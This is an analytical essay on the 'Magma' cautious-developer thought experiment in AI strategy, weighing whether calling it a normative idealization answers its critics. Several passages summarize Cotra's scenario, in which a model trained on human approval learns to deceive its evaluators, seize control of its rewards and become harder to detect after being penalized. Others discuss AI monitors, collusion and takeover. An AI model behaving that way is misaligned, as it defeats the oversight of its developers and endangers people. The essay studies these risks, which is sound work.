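# The cautious leading AI developer as a deliberate idealization: do the defences work?

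## What the thought experiment assumes and advises

Some writers on AI strategy work out their advice by imagining a company that is close to building transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating research. The company has a small lead over its rivals and sincerely wants to avoid a catastrophe. The writers then ask what this cautious leader should do. Critics object that no such company exists, and that advice written for it may mislead people who have to deal with real companies. Defenders reply that the company is a deliberate idealization, and that the writers assume something they know to be unlikely in order to find out what good conduct would look like. To judge that reply, we need to know fairly exactly what the thought experiment assumes and what advice follows from it.

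### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky developed the exercise most fully in *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, a series of essays that began in 2022. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and was partly trying to decide what to fund. Many actions that would help if AI develops in one way would do harm if it develops in another. Slowing everybody down makes sense if the main danger is that the technology itself goes wrong, but slowing the more responsible developers is a mistake if the main danger is that the wrong country or company develops it first. Someone who does not know which danger is greater, or whether the decisive events are five years off or fifty, can say very little about what to do now.

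He got around this by answering the strategic questions for a single case that people can picture. Nearcasting means reasoning about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world much like today's. The word comes from "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election if it were held today. That is easier than predicting the result on the actual date.

Karnofsky offered several reasons for working this way and called all of them speculative. A nearcast gives people a starting point, because once they know what they would do in the near case, they can ask how a later arrival would change the answer. It also directs attention to the cases where preparation matters most, because if transformative AI comes soon, the world will have had little time to change or react. And people can repeat the exercise every few years and watch how the conclusions move. He included this last reason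 because feedback of any kind is scarce in this field, though he did not think the exercise was a good feedback loop for learning.

His main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards, and he considered its conclusions far less trustworthy than those of good natural science. He hoped to tell robust themes from details too specific to rely on, just as one can predict that the average global temperature will rise over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

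### Where Magma comes from

The imaginary company in these essays is called Magma. Karnofsky took the name and much of the technical picture from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose *Without specific countermeasures*, a long analysis of how AI systems might come to overpower humanity, appeared in the same year. Cotra's Magma is far less careful than Karnofsky's.

She argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not under three simplifying assumptions. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, even if those models could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as the models grow and the tasks get harder. The third is that companies make what she called a "naive safety effort", working hard to make their models behave well in day-to-day use but taking only basic precautions against a takeover.

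Her Magma trains a single model, Alex, by rewarding it for work that human evaluators approve of. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher reward than honesty does. Alex understands its own training well, so the training pushes it to always look safe while manipulating people when that earns more reward. Later Magma uses many copies of Alex for scientific research in the outside world. The humans lose track of what the copies are doing, and at some point seizing control of the rewards becomes a better strategy than earning them. If Magma catches an early attempt, it penalizes the behaviour, which is likely to make Alex more patient and its intentions harder to detect.

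Cotra wanted to know what would happen if nobody took special measures, so that others could then discuss such measures, and she said that Karnofsky would do so. She did not claim that companies would be this careless. Magma therefore began as a pessimistic idealization, a baseline against which to measure precautions. Karnofsky kept the name, the training method and the danger but changed the company's character, so the two Magmas share little beyond their technology.

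### The assumptions

In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can develop transformative AI within about a year, and they have not already done so without noticing. The company therefore knows roughly where it stands and can tell others. When Karnofsky was writing, his impression was that companies disagreed radically about which of them would end up mattering most.

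The assumed training method is "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, developers give a model a very wide range of difficult work, approve or disapprove of what it does, and repeat this until the model is good at winning approval. The assumption matters because it raises Cotra's problem, which is that a model that has learned to win approval may not have learned to do what its developers want, and the two cases look alike from the outside.

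Magma can also delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety, without much chance that a competitor deploys something similar in the meantime. This interval is its lead, and Magma "spends" the lead by using the time on safety instead of further capability. Karnofsky allowed two explanations for the lead. Magma may have better funding, algorithms or staff than anyone else, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. In the second case, Magma need not be far ahead, because its competitors' restraint protects its lead. The 6 to 24 months cover only the time before someone could match Magma's first transformative systems. The whole scenario may last longer, because Magma keeps trying to stay ahead.

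Otherwise the world has changed little. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it cannot yet automate science. Growth has not become "explosive", by which Karnofsky meant more than 30% a year, very roughly ten times the current rate. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside a model. Together with the first assumption, this implies a very abrupt change from a familiar world to an unfamiliar one. Karnofsky said this abruptness was a key way in which reality was likely to differ from his scenario. He kept it because one momentous decision is easier to think about than the twentieth decision in a year to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system.

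Karnofsky introduced the good-actor assumption when he turned from how to make AI safe to what to do with it. He assumed that Magma does what it can to bring about a good long-run outcome for humanity, "in actuality, not just in intention". This standard is demanding, because a company whose founders sincerely fear a catastrophe could still fail to meet it if investors pushed the founders off course, or if the founders persuaded themselves that whatever suited the company also suited humanity. Even under this assumption, Magma is not all-knowing, and its safety work may still fail for technical reasons. Karnofsky called the set-up relatively rosy and defended it as the right way to bring out many strategies that might be possible.

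Karnofsky gave Magma an equally well-intentioned partner, IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency whose name plays on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit that monitors companies with their permission to a treaty-backed agency. Karnofsky mostly pictured a flexible body that relies mainly on its reputation, with governments following its recommendations by default. Including IAIA lets him assign jobs that a company cannot credibly do itself, such as judging its competitors. He also assumed that Magma and IAIA trust each other. Without that trust, he expected Magma to fall back on steps that do not need the agency's help, and he allowed that the agency might even act against Magma.

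### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma faces two risks. Action risk is the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe. For example, Magma might train a powerful system to make money or cure cancer, but the system acquires an unintended goal and disempowers people once it finds a way to do so. Inaction risk is the risk that Magma holds back and a less careful actor's AI causes the catastrophe instead. Refusing to build the technology removes action risk but leaves inaction risk, and may make it worse, since whoever goes ahead may well be more reckless than Magma.

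Some invented figures show how the two interact. Suppose that deploying today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, that a year of safety work would cut this to 5%, and that a rival's system would carry a 40% chance. Let *r* be the probability that the rival deploys during that year. Ignoring what the rival might do later, the risk of waiting is 40% × *r* + 5% × (1 − *r*). At *r* = 10%, this is 8.5%, well below the 20% risk of deploying today, so Magma should wait. Waiting stops being the safer choice when *r* reaches about 43%. Assuming a lead of 6 to 24 months amounts to setting *r* close to zero, and much of the case for patience depends on that assumption.

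Karnofsky concluded that Magma's overriding aim should be to lower the odds that less cautious actors cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. A system that is both powerful and safe would help with both, so he divided the story into phases based on whether anyone has such a system yet.

### The advice, phase by phase

In Phase 1, when nobody has one, Magma's central task is alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The advice is fairly concrete. Magma should make its approval accurate, so that training does not reward undetected cheating. It should search for unusual inputs that lead a model to misbehave and penalize the misbehaviour it finds, because a deployed model will have opportunities that were absent from training. It should also set AI systems with different abilities and incentives to check one another, because one system may spot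 openings for deception that a human would miss. This could fail if the systems collude, or if their disagreements are too hard for people to settle. Karnofsky treated the danger of collusion as a major open question.

Magma should also actively look for problems that its safety checks have missed. It might take code that its normal process has passed as safe and spend a hundred times the usual effort examining it. If the audit finds a hidden problem, the company should conclude that its methods do not work well enough, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just correcting that one behaviour.

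Much of this goes beyond what a firm would do just to get a useful product, and some of it takes calendar time that extra staff cannot replace. For example, writing a secure operating system takes longer than patching particular flaws, even with AI help. The developer's lead is meant to provide this time. Karnofsky did not promise that the measures would be enough, and he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

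Magma needs security as well as alignment, for two reasons. Thieves might steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and run the model with no precautions. Magma must also contain its own systems while it is still unsure of them.

Deals with rivals are meant to reduce the pressure to race. They range from limited agreements on sharing information to mergers. A rival that holds shares in Magma has a reason to want it to succeed. Karnofsky thought such deals might become easier once everyone could see that Magma was ahead.

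Magma should freely publish information that mainly helps to make systems safer, such as evidence that models deceive their supervisors, and guard information that would mainly speed up other developers. Much information does both, and Magma and IAIA might share it with cautious developers but not careless ones. He did not say how they should decide who counts as cautious. This omission is awkward because selective sharing depends on that judgement, and every company has a motive to rate itself well.

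Meanwhile, IAIA monitors the major projects, presses them to take adequate precautions and spreads what Magma has learned. Karnofsky said one could think of this as getting other projects to act like Magma.

Phase 2 begins when Magma can be confident that some of its systems are both transformative and safe, while other actors may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma uses its safe systems to find and patch security holes before a hostile AI can exploit them, and to raise the alarm when they detect signs of dangerous activity. Ordinary commercial products also help, since safe systems used throughout the economy leave less money and influence for unsafe ones to gain. Magma offers its alignment methods to the world, and IAIA may require other developers to at least match the test results those methods would achieve. Magma also keeps improving its own capabilities so that safe systems stay ahead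 of unsafe ones, and it guards against misuse, because a system that obeys its users will also obey those who intend harm.

Karnofsky gave reasons this might not work. Safety measures that succeed at first may fail on more advanced systems. Careless developers may outspend the careful ones. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems can do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources.

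Karnofsky also discussed drastic measures in case things go that way, in this phase or the one before it. IAIA might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development around the world by any means necessary, including cyberattack and the credible threat of military force. In the most extreme case, Magma and IAIA might advocate deploying a system that has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because others are about to deploy something worse. Karnofsky wanted this to be a true last resort, with a high bar, because actors are naturally biased towards thinking that the world is better off if they act first. This warning is in tension with the good-actor assumption. A developer that actually does what is best, rather than only intending to, would not need it, so Karnofsky was evidently also writing here for readers who might fall short of that standard.

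By Phase 3 the risk of a world run by misaligned AI is very low, and the remaining dangers come from people. Some individuals or governments may try to use advanced technology to seize power and keep it. If several make credible bids for global dominance, a company like Magma might back a beneficial coalition and lobby it to govern well, while IAIA tries to broker an enforceable compromise. If the world still resembles today's, with a number of governments that mostly respect one another's borders, the aim is to make people more capable and more inclined to care about everyone's good.

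In 2022 Karnofsky used the thought experiment to advise real AI laboratories to build extremely strong information security, prepare legal arrangements for sharing findings with trusted competitors, and get to know the officials they would need to call if transformative AI turned out to be imminent. He thought work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already, though he did not favour pushing for an actual regulator at that time. He also thought anything that increased the number of incautious developers would make success much harder to imagine.

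### Later versions and the dispute

Other authors have since used the cautious leader. Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for "a responsible AI developer", again called Magma. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, from the same year, includes a plan for a company whose lead is only two to nine months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, includes a similar case among its alternatives, a "Plan C" that Timewell, a Japanese firm, summarizes as using up some of the lead on safety.

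Critics object that no such company exists, since every real developer answers to investors, customers and its own ambitions. They add that no developer has enough of a lead to wait 6 to 24 months safely, because its rivals are too close behind. They also suspect that the thought experiment flatters real laboratories, since any of them can cast itself as Magma and treat its own race to the front as a service to humanity. And they say that focusing on a company overlooks governments, which have powers that no company has and may take over its decisions.

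Defenders answer that the exercise is about what a good actor should do, so the absence of good actors does not refute it. They say that it endorses no real laboratory, and that a company gets no credit for believing it resembles Magma. They also argue that the lessons carry over to other actors, including governments and coalitions, which would face much the same choice between action risk and inaction risk if they held the lead.

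## Telling a recommendation from a forecast

Defenders of the cautious leader say they are recommending a course of action, and that evidence about what companies will probably do cannot refute a recommendation. They are right about the logic. Doctors tell patients to finish their antibiotics, knowing that many will stop once they feel better, and the advice is still good. A critic has to show that following the advice would do harm, that something else would work better, or that the patient is unable to follow it. However, the recommendation for the cautious leader is mixed with claims about the world, and this defence does not support those claims.

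### Unlikely and unable

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that a standard can be correct even if we have good reason to think that nobody will ever meet it, because people may be unwilling to meet it rather than unable. He makes this argument in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), and at greater length in his book *Utopophobia* (2020). Philosophers widely accept that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Some critics of demanding theories of justice conclude that these theories must be false, because people are too selfish to live as they require. Estlund replies that this selfishness shows only that people are unlikely to comply. On his account, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed when she tried and didn't give up. A man who dumps his rubbish at the roadside may be certain to do it again, and may sincerely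 say that he can't bring himself to stop, but he would succeed if he tried. His selfishness therefore explains his behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

Estlund was writing about justice, as were the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Charles Mills, whose arguments are also relevant here. None of them discussed AI developers, and they are not responsible for the application of their arguments to Magma.

Estlund's point answers the common objection that a real chief executive would rather expand the company than spend a year on safety, because she could spend the year on safety if she chose to. It is less effective against the objection that investors would replace any chief executive who tried. If she tried and did not give up, she would lose her job and the company would go ahead without her. She cannot make the company wait, although the company as a whole, including its directors and investors,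 could do so. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether the advice is addressed to her or to the whole company. Estlund treated the obligations of groups as a separate puzzle, because a group may be able to do something that no member can do alone, and if the group doesn't do it, it is hard to say who has failed.

The argument also doesn't justify assuming that the developer has a long lead. A company three weeks ahead of its closest rival will probably be overtaken if it waits a year, however good its intentions.

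The likelihood that a company will behave like Magma also matters to anyone deciding where to put money or effort. A person can agree that AI companies should behave this way and still decline to fund work that is useful only if one of them does. Karnofsky was partly choosing grants, so he could not ignore the odds, even though they do not settle what a good developer should do.

### What Karnofsky claimed at the time

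In the 2022 essay that introduces the good-actor assumption, Karnofsky said he would discuss what Magma would "ideally" do, admitted that the set-up was rosy, and gave his reason for choosing it. This makes the normative reply more convincing than it would be if defenders had thought of it only after critics pointed out that Magma does not exist.

He also did two things that make the essay easy to misread. First, he wrote much of it in the present tense and warned readers that he would not flag his uncertainty heavily, so a sentence in which Magma shares its findings with other developers looks just like a forecast. Second, he thought that anyone who accepted his broad picture should accept several real-world conclusions about what to do now, such as making laboratories much more secure.

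Getting from "Magma should do this" to "we should prepare for this" also depends on facts. For example, transformative AI has to arrive roughly as he described, and somebody has to have time to spend when it does. Calling the exercise normative defends the account of Magma's duties but not the step from those duties to present advice, and that step is most readers' reason to take an interest in Magma.

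### Sorting the premises

One way to find out how much the reply covers is to ask, for each premise, whether the actor receiving the advice could make it true by deciding to. If so, the premise is part of the recommendation, and the fact that the actor will probably decide otherwise is no objection. If the premise depends on the technology or on other people's decisions, it is descriptive, and evidence can refute it. Several premises combine both kinds of claim, which have to be separated before anyone can usefully argue about them.

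| Premise | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer should put avoiding catastrophe ahead of its own profit and standing | Normative | A moral argument that it has other duties |
| Magma does what is best for humanity in fact, and does not merely intend to | Mixed: Magma chooses its aim, but whether it judges correctly and succeeds is a matter of fact | Evidence that well-meaning companies misjudge what is best |
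| Magma could build transformative AI within about a year, and knows it | Descriptive | Evidence about the technology and about companies' ability to predict it |
| No rival is likely to deploy a comparable system for 6 to 24 months | Descriptive | Evidence that rivals follow more closely |
| Training on human approval can produce a model that deceives its developers | Descriptive | Experiments on models trained in this way |
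| If Magma holds back, somebody less careful may go ahead | Descriptive | Evidence that the others would also wait |
| Governments by default follow the recommendations of IAIA, the imaginary international agency | Mixed: advice to governments, but a forecast as far as Magma is concerned | Evidence about how governments treat such bodies |
| Magma may run a real risk of catastrophe to prevent a greater one | Mixed: a moral view about imposing risk, joined to an estimate of two risks | A moral objection, or different estimates |

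The normative reply protects the first premise in the table and the normative part of each mixed premise, but only from the objection that nobody will comply. Critics can still argue that the moral view is mistaken.

The premise about governments can be a recommendation to one reader and a forecast to another. An official who reads that governments should heed a competent agency can act on it, while Magma can only estimate whether governments will. Similarly, the premise about less careful developers is a forecast when Magma relies on it, but it would be an excuse if a less careful developer's own executives used it to justify going ahead.

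The advice also depends on the descriptive premises more than one might expect. On the invented figures for Magma's choice, the comparison favours deploying once a rival's chance of deploying within the year passes about 43%, even though Magma is just as conscientious as before. A critic who disputes the assumed lead is therefore disputing the recommendation itself, and replying that the scenario is normative does not answer the criticism.

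### Abstraction and idealization

Defenders sometimes describe Magma as a simplified company, which makes the assumptions sound harmless. Onora O'Neill's *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987) gives a reason to be more careful. It distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out some of a thing's features without denying that it has them, from idealization, which assumes features the thing doesn't have. A road map that leaves out the trees is an abstraction, and drivers can trust it because their routes don't depend on the trees. If the map includes a bridge nobody has built, it is an idealization, and any route that uses the bridge will fail. O'Neill objected that theorists often present idealizations as abstractions, for instance when they assume people with fully consistent preferences and describe this as merely abstracting from human detail.

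Karnofsky abstracted by not saying which country Magma is in or what it sells. He idealized by making Magma good in fact as well as in intention, and by giving it an agency that it trusts and that trusts it. On O'Neill's view, conclusions that rest on these idealized assumptions apply only to a company that satisfies them.

The best defence is that the idealization sits in an "if" clause, so nobody has asserted anything false. "If a developer were good and had a year to spare, it should spend the year like this" can be true even if no such developer exists. Idealizing can also help people find measures they would otherwise have missed. Someone may think of Karnofsky's intensive audit of code that has already passed as safe by imagining an ideally good company, but the audit does not depend on the company's being that good. Sharing dangerous findings only with cautious developers is different,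 because somebody has to judge fairly who is cautious. The defence therefore covers only the advice that still makes sense without the idealization, and people have to check this for each measure separately.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office, GO-Science, describes five possible futures but leaves out any policy response by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. If the omission only leaves the government's response open, it is an abstraction. If it means that the government does nothing, it is also an idealization, though not an optimistic one. Either way, officials have to add the good conduct themselves and see what difference it makes, whereas Karnofsky wrote it into his story.

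Charles Mills took O'Neill's distinction further in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He criticized political philosophers who wrote at length about perfectly just societies and said almost nothing about slavery, racism or the subordination of women. In his view, they treated the central facts of actual societies as departures from the ideal that could wait until later, and their silence served the people who benefited from those facts. A critic could object to Magma on similar grounds. If AI is dangerous partly because the people who build it are ambitious, secretive, answerable to investors and inclined to believe whatever suits them, then the good-actor assumption leaves a large part of the danger out of the analysis.

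Karnofsky has a fairly good defence against this, because he kept those vices in the story and gave them to Magma's rivals. Inaction risk consists largely of other developers' carelessness, IAIA exists to watch companies that might be dangerous, and in the last phase the main threat comes from people trying to seize power. Cotra also covers a non-ideal case, in which a much less careful company has the same technology. The charge of silence therefore fails, but Mills's point still applies to where the vices are placed. An executive at a leading laboratory who reads the essays as being about her own company will learn a good deal about what competitors may do wrong and rather little about how her own colleagues may fool themselves. The main exception is Karnofsky's warning that actors tend to think the world is better off if they act first.

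### A talk that mixed the two

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, said in a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2023 that he was drawing heavily on Karnofsky's analysis, though he disagreed with some of it and did not claim Karnofsky's endorsement. His Magma faces the same two risks as Karnofsky's, and most of its choices lie between leaving its AI idle and using it as fully as possible.

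Near the start he himself raised the difference between normative and descriptive claims and said that he would "blend" the two. He did this because he expected that much of what developers ought to do as powerful AI approached would be obvious to them, so accounts of what they would do and what they should do would not differ much.

In the talk, Shlegeris began with a plan that he called entirely descriptive, the one a company would follow if it wanted to make as much money as possible. The company trains a model on cheap, plentiful text and then on the tasks it cares about, with people rating the answers. This leaves the company exposed to the kind of deception that Cotra described. Shlegeris then described an improved plan, which overlaps with Karnofsky's advice. The company uses AI systems to help the raters, and it constructs situations that appear to give a model the chance to do something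 catastrophic, to see whether it takes that chance. He thought almost anyone would think of using AI to help raters, which makes that step a prediction about companies as well as his advice to them.

Mixing a recommendation with a forecast does no harm while the two agree. When they differ, a listener cannot tell which objections matter. The objection that companies will not bother to build these tests counts against the plan as a forecast but not as advice. Someone who says that no company should deploy a system at such odds is objecting to the advice, and replying that companies will deploy anyway does not answer them.

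Shlegeris made the second of these objections himself. In a preface he added when he published the transcript, he regretted having been far too relaxed about the risks. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if laboratories followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within the next ten years, and he called it totally unacceptable for them to impose that risk on the world unilaterally. He wished he had said that developers in Magma's position should almost always put a lot of effort into finding alternatives to deployment. He thought the plan made sense only in dire circumstances, which would result from a massive failure by society to coordinate.

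He offered two explanations for the lapse. His estimate of the risk had once been much higher, and he often argued with people who were even more pessimistic, so 10–20% had come to feel low. He also thought of his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, which left it to others to keep them out of bad situations.

In the preface, Shlegeris still thought it likely that something even riskier would happen, and that it was worth trying to get developers to do at least as well as the plan. He conceded that he had treated as fixed some circumstances that people could change, but not that the plan was wrong for a developer with nothing better available. He now thought it plausible that people should aim for enough coordination to bring the overall risk down to about 1%, for instance by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. By his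 figures, changing the circumstances would reduce the risk at least tenfold, so the plan left out the most valuable recommendation.

This is close to the kind of omission Mills had in mind. The scenario took the race for granted and left out the question of whether anybody was entitled to take part in it. Karnofsky was less open to this criticism because he had said that deliberately taking a real risk with one's own system should be a last resort.

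### A scenario that labels itself

The AI Futures Project tried to avoid the confusion by telling readers which kind of document they were reading. Its *AI 2027* (2025) was a forecast, and in a footnote the project denied mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, appeared on 9 July 2026. On its blog the project called the new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but added that it was plausible enough to aim for. The scenario's front page, as Timewell quotes it, has the slightly weaker "primarily a recommendation", which is more accurate because most of the events in a story of this kind have to be predictions of some sort. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the scenario, described it as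 a positive vision that involves "more freaky predictions".

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by Joshua Turner and the group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains why someone would write a recommendation as a story. They thought that many proposals fail when their advocates try to write down a plausible sequence of events in which the proposal makes things better. "Win the race against China", for example, leaves out what the winner does during the year before China catches up. While drafting their own scenario, they had the US and China agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their actual policy priorities as a result.

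They did not claim that passing the test makes a policy good. They compared it to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which rules out unrealistic bids but doesn't show which firm should get the contract. They also named several drawbacks. A scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, because it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability". People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail.

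The test is hard to reconcile with the good-actor assumption. One of the faults that Turner and Kokotajlo looked for is an actor that departs from its incentives for no apparent reason, and one of their trial questions was what happens if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. Magma would seem to fail this test, as would the American government in *Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026 that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

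The two can be reconciled if authors stipulate good conduct only for the actor they are advising, say openly that they have done so, and let everyone else follow their incentives. Turner and Kokotajlo allowed for this when they asked authors to state their reasons wherever actors depart from their own interests. Some of the group's role-playing exercises, which Kokotajlo described in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), come close to this. In about ten of roughly a hundred exercises, the organizers stipulated that the United States and China had informally agreed to want something like Plan A, then left the players to work out the details or let the deal collapse. These games went much better on average than the others, but some still ended in disaster. In one, the players restricted computing power without making research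 public, and they learned little about alignment over several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. About ten games run by the people who wrote the plan are weak evidence that it works, but they show how to hold the recommended decision fixed without assuming that it succeeds.

The label did not stop people arguing about which parts were recommendations. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt a bit bad about this, since the team had noticed the problem before publication and could have been clearer. He said readers should treat everything as a prediction of what would follow, apart from the key recommendations, which a supplement sets out, but that there were too many grey areas to go through. In the scenario, for example, Americans receive a dividend from the wealth that AI creates, and foreigners receive a smaller one. The team recommends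 a dividend with some foreign aid and would prefer equal payments in the long run, but it wrote in smaller payments abroad because it thought a real government would do that. A reader could easily mistake the unequal payments for the team's ideal.

Séb Krier, an AI policy writer who had worked for the UK government, objected to scenarios in general because they blur descriptive, predictive and normative statements into a single story, and because so much detail can make the story seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says he misrepresented much of the proposal but partly grants this point. It expresses regret that the scenario did not do better, and calls the blurring an inherent difficulty of the format. It still defends scenarios as better than the usual policy paper, which can avoid making any real claims about the future.

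They answered factual objections with arguments about the facts, not by saying that the plan was a recommendation. When Krier doubted that China would sign, they replied that China's position is already bad and will get worse as American AI improves. When he doubted that the economy would grow explosively, they pointed to their published reasoning. These were the right sort of answers, because the premises are descriptive. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, repeated an estimate that the authorities could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. That premise is descriptive too, and if the true figure were 60%, calling the plan a recommendation would not excuse the error.

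Some critics accepted that the scenario was a recommendation and still objected to it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) treats it as an account of what one ought to do, and argues that attempting the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals and would destroy things the critic values. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought that the scenario left its political assumptions unstated. He wrote that it presupposes leaders who already see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, and that it omits the possibility that the American government takes over the AI companies. Another reader, commenting elsewhere on the project's announcement, noticed that the scenario distinguishes the interests of the American president, Congress and company heads but treats China as a single actor, although China's rulers might lose power under a deal that made its citizens rich. This objection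 applies the authors' own test of whether the scenario follows the actors' incentives.

Kokotajlo treats the odds much as Estlund would. He and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it did. He thought the requirement for companies to publish all their research was probably the least likely part, but he still recommended it. They had, however, already considered feasibility when designing the plan. They ruled out advice that amounted to doing whatever they said forever, because no government could accept it, and then looked for the best remaining option. Kokotajlo also changed his mind on grounds of feasibility after publication. The scenario has almost no serious American regulation before the deal with China, but he came to think that the United States should regulate its own companies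 first, because this was both more likely to happen and more likely to persuade China. He would have had no reason to revise the recommendation if he had thought that evidence about what governments will do was irrelevant to it.

One reader of the announcement asked why the governments in the story, with that much political will, do not dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he was unsure. He worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many. This was a reasonable answer, and it depended entirely on facts about secret projects. He could not have rejected the more drastic plan as unlikely, because he and his co-authors had already set that objection aside for their own plan. Anyone who stipulates good conduct has to decide how much to stipulate, and calling the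 exercise normative does not settle how much.

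## Testing the advice on a developer that falls short of the ideal

Calling Magma's conduct a recommendation answers the objection that no company will behave that well, but not the worry that a company might behave that well for a while and then stop. The first steps recommended to the cautious leader, building powerful AI and staying ahead of rivals, also bring money and prestige. The later step of using the lead to work on safety means giving up some of both. A company could easily take the first steps and skip the later one, which would be partial compliance with the plan. The first steps may be bad advice for such a company, even though they would be good advice for Magma.

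### The theory of the second best

Economists met a similar problem when they asked what a government should do if it cannot make an economy fully efficient. An efficient economy must meet several conditions, for instance that the price of each good equals the cost of making one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even if the government still can. A policy that brings the economy closer to the ideal in one respect may therefore leave people worse off.

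*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarizes an example from the original paper. A small country produces one good, say bread, and imports two others, say wine and cheese, with the same duty on both imports. The duties lead people to buy too much bread and too little wine and cheese, and the best policy would be to abolish both duties. Now suppose that the duty on wine has to stay and the government can change only the duty on cheese.

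The best duty on cheese depends on whether people eat it with bread, with wine or in place of both, and it is not zero in any of these cases, even though abolishing the duty looks like progress. If people eat cheese with bread, the government should tax cheese more heavily than wine, because a higher price for cheese discourages them from buying bread, and they already buy too much of it. If they eat it with wine, the government should subsidize cheese to encourage them to buy more wine. If cheese replaces both bread and wine, the best duty is between zero and the duty on wine.

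For an AI developer, staying ahead of rivals is like cutting the duty on cheese. It is part of the best plan, but whether it helps depends on what else is in place. The theorem removes the presumption that copying Magma in one respect is an improvement, but it doesn't prove that a company that falls short of the ideal should do the opposite of what Magma would do.

Some advice is safer to copy than others. Economists pointed out in the 1960s that the theorem doesn't apply where two parts of an economy don't affect each other. Lipsey agreed, but said he knew of few cases, if any, where anyone had demonstrated such a separation. AI development probably has no perfectly separate parts either. Still, protecting a model's weights from theft is useful whether or not the company later slows down, while the safety value of a lead comes almost entirely from what the company does with it.

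Critics also complained that second-best theory assumes a benevolent policymaker, much as critics of Magma complain about the good-actor assumption. Lipsey replied that the proof assumes nothing about motives, since it only predicts the results of a policy, whatever the reason for adopting it. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, since a conscientious company whose lead is too short and a greedy one that refuses to use up a long lead both lack something the plan requires, and either may do harm by carrying out the rest.

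Lipsey did not think that anyone could calculate the best policy for a whole economy with all its imperfections. He recommended looking for particular improvements in particular situations, using theory, evidence and a lot of judgement. When he asked graduate students about a market with a tax on it, they typically suggested removing the tax without considering the side effects. Strategists make the same mistake if they approach a real company's decision by asking only what Magma would do.

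### Professor Procrastinate

In the trade example, the government has to accept the duty on wine. A developer's situation is odder because the obstacle may be its own later failure to use up its lead, even though it could. Philosophers disagree about whether people should plan around their own future failures, and they usually discuss the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter covered in a 1986 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith.

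A graduate student asks a professor to comment on a paper that he will soon present to a possible employer. If she agrees and writes the comments, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will ask somebody else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, he will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

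Actualists say she should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, and they don't think her laziness cancels her duty.

The two sides need not disagree about what she can do. She can write the comments in that she could sit down and write them when the day comes. But there may be nothing she could resolve today that would get her to do it. Smith came to think that moral principles should concern only what a person can bring about by wanting it now, since people have no practical use for instructions that go beyond this.

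Possibilism has the uncomfortable consequence that the professor has a duty to agree even if somebody would die because she failed to write the comments. Possibilists reply that this duty is unconditional, and that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she won't write the comments. Critics complain that actualism lets people off too easily, because the professor escapes a duty that a more diligent colleague would have, and only through her own fault. Simple versions of actualism also produce duties that nobody could fulfil together. The professor ought to agree and write the comments, because that is better than declining, but she also ought to decline, because that is better than agreeing without writing them.

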